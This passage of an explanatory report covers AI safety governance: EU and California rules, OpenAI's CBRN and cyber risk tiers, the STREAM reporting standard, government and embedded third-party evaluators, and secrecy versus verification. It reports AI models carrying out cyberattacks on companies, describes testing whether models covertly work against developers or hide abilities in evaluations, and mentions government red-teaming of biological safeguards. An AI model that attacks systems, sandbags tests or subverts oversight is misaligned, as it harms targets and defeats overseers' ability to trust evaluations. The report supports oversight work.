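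The EU's Code requires more before release than California's law does. A developer must give the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based on the Code's safety and security chapter, with sections on independent assessors, monitoring after release and readiness for serious incidents. The Code is closer to a complete early-warning system than California's law, although developers still choose their own tiers.

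Authorities can also use older laws. California relied on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over cyberattacks by its models. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Lawsuits may make companies more careful, but they are filed after an incident has happened.

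### OpenAI's answer to the new laws

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy. A large developer can be penalized for not following the framework it publishes under SB 53, so commitments in the newer document carry more legal weight.

The framework sorts CBRN abilities into three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that add little to public information or give experts minor help. Tiers 2 and 3 use almost the same wording as the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI says this system "quantifies" a model's abilities, but the tier descriptions contain no numbers, so the tiers are probably not measurable in the sense the EU Code requires.

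A model can also reach the highest tier, leaving no tier above it. OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks matches the Critical threshold that it said Astra had reached in September. If the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, OpenAI needs a fourth tier for cyberattacks. In biology, OpenAI has not announced a model at Tier 3, so the highest tier can still serve as a warning.

In other respects the framework improves on the 2025 policy. It lets OpenAI treat a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. OpenAI had already done this for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but its written procedure did not include the option. The framework treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower limit on a model's ability. It also says that some tests can rule out danger if a model fails them, but that passing them does not prove the model is dangerous.

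OpenAI's figure for severe harm, more than 50 deaths, is narrower than California's, which counts deaths and serious injuries together. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack killed 14 people and injured thousands. A similar attack aided by an AI model would probably pass California's threshold on injuries alone but fall well short of OpenAI's figure. OpenAI gives its figure as an example of severe harm, not a strict minimum, so it could still count such an attack, but using the law's wording would have removed the doubt.

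Every six months, OpenAI will consider whether to update the report on its most capable models covered by the EU AI Act. It need not do so if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception is sensible if the new model arrives on time, but if its release is delayed, the old report stays in place while people find new uses for the old model.

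OpenAI's framework describes how the company finds, investigates and fixes safety incidents, but it promises only to meet the legal deadlines for reporting them outside the company. It says OpenAI "may" ask external experts for their views. The framework does not mention New York or Illinois. New York's 72-hour reporting limit will give the company much less time than California's 15 days.

### What a model report should contain

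The laws require developers to publish information but hardly specify what a good report looks like. The STREAM standard of August 2025 tries to fill that gap for chemical and biological tests. Its writers consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template that developers can fill in. The standard asks for information under six headings:

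- how the test relates to a particular threat, and what result would cause concern
- how the testers built and graded it
- how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability
- how the model scored, and how uncertain the score is
- how people or other models did on the same test
- how the results affected the developer's conclusion

Published reports tend to cover some of these headings better than others. The reports on Claude Opus 4 and Beam gave scores for many biological tests, but Anthropic did not explain what the margins on its planning trial meant, and Reflection did not mention the expert score in chemistry. Both companies could have published these ordinary facts about method without helping an attacker.

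A complete report is not necessarily reassuring, because a developer could describe a saturated test perfectly and still learn nothing from it. STREAM helps readers notice saturation by letting them see that every recent model beats the experts. OpenAI similarly argues that a useful report on an outside evaluation specifies which claim the test was meant to support.

### Government institutes and embedded assessors

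Organizations outside the company can also test its models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates OpenAI's models for chemical and biological abilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute tests both capabilities and safeguards. In its capability tests, leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some written biology tasks.

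In 2025 the UK institute looked for weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the institute had access to unreleased prototypes, versions with some protections removed, and the models' written reasoning. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and the company responded with engineering and policy changes and further training. Because one safeguard can hide a fault in another, an outsider with only the public product would probably have missed some of these problems.

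These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer could end them or withhold a model. CNA reports that US legislators are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

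| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

None of them is tasked with measuring help with weapons. Their work still matters for weapons tests, because a low score means little if the model may have hidden its ability. If Apollo finds that models do not subvert tests, or that the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt, developers will have more reason to trust low biology scores. Neither finding would show how much a high-scoring model helps a novice.

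Thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme also falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Altman pledged that evaluators would have the same access as employees, but each assessor gets the access that OpenAI decides its task requires. Thezvi still praised the choice of assessors and hoped that this first phase would lead to fuller access.

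Developers already hire specialist biology testers, such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. An embedded team of biologists could check whether test tasks resemble real obstacles, read failed answers and examine records of blocked requests. OpenAI has not announced such a team.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the similarly named AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against disease. It will first work on detecting emerging biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement gives it no role in deciding whether a language model has crossed a capability threshold.

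The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing power and model credits, and Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) uses "early warning systems" in the same public-health sense, for tools that help experts notice and interpret signs of disease. Such a system would also detect natural outbreaks, so it would be worth funding even if no one ever misused a model.

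### Secrecy and verification

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of their weapons tests secret, since published test questions could help an attacker or end up in training data. Anthropic also withheld the names in its biology cases to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI promises to publish high-level findings and methods when doing so creates no hazard.

But secrecy also protects companies with badly designed tests, and it makes true warnings hard to believe. Anthropic published its misuse cases while preparing to sell shares to the public, two days after one of its researchers resigned over safety. A reader could suspect the company of exaggerating the threat to look vigilant, or of leaving out worse cases to protect its reputation. Without names, dates of individual requests or overall figures, outsiders cannot rule out either.

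Developers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing a test's statistics and keeping the task itself secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing the number of participants, the spread of scores, the comparison group or the threshold the developer chose beforehand. Those facts are enough to check some important claims, such as whether the planning trial for Claude Opus 4 was large enough to show that its result was below Anthropic's threshold.

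Someone has to read a test's questions and answers to judge whether the task was realistic and the graders competent, because statistics cannot show this. The reviewer should be able to handle hazardous information and should not depend on the developer's approval. Government institutes are well suited to this, particularly for nuclear weapons. Their findings would be more useful if they published an assessment of each test's quality along with its result.

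Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers a possible model. As thezvi quotes the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects what readers can conclude. It needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing anything it learned from an employee and cannot establish independently, and it can report OpenAI's refusal to provide one. In biology the assessor would have to remove more of the evidence, so readers would depend more on its reputation and its freedom to publish an unwelcome verdict.

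Secrecy also limits what others can learn from incident reports. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that California exempts the reports from public-records requests, and that the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual, anonymised summary. The summaries begin in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report candidly, and state officials can share a report with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. But other developers could not learn from an anonymised count which safeguard had failed, nor could a company that makes DNA to order learn what kind of request to look for. They would need a technical warning within days, with the hazardous details removed, and SB 53 does not require anyone to send one.
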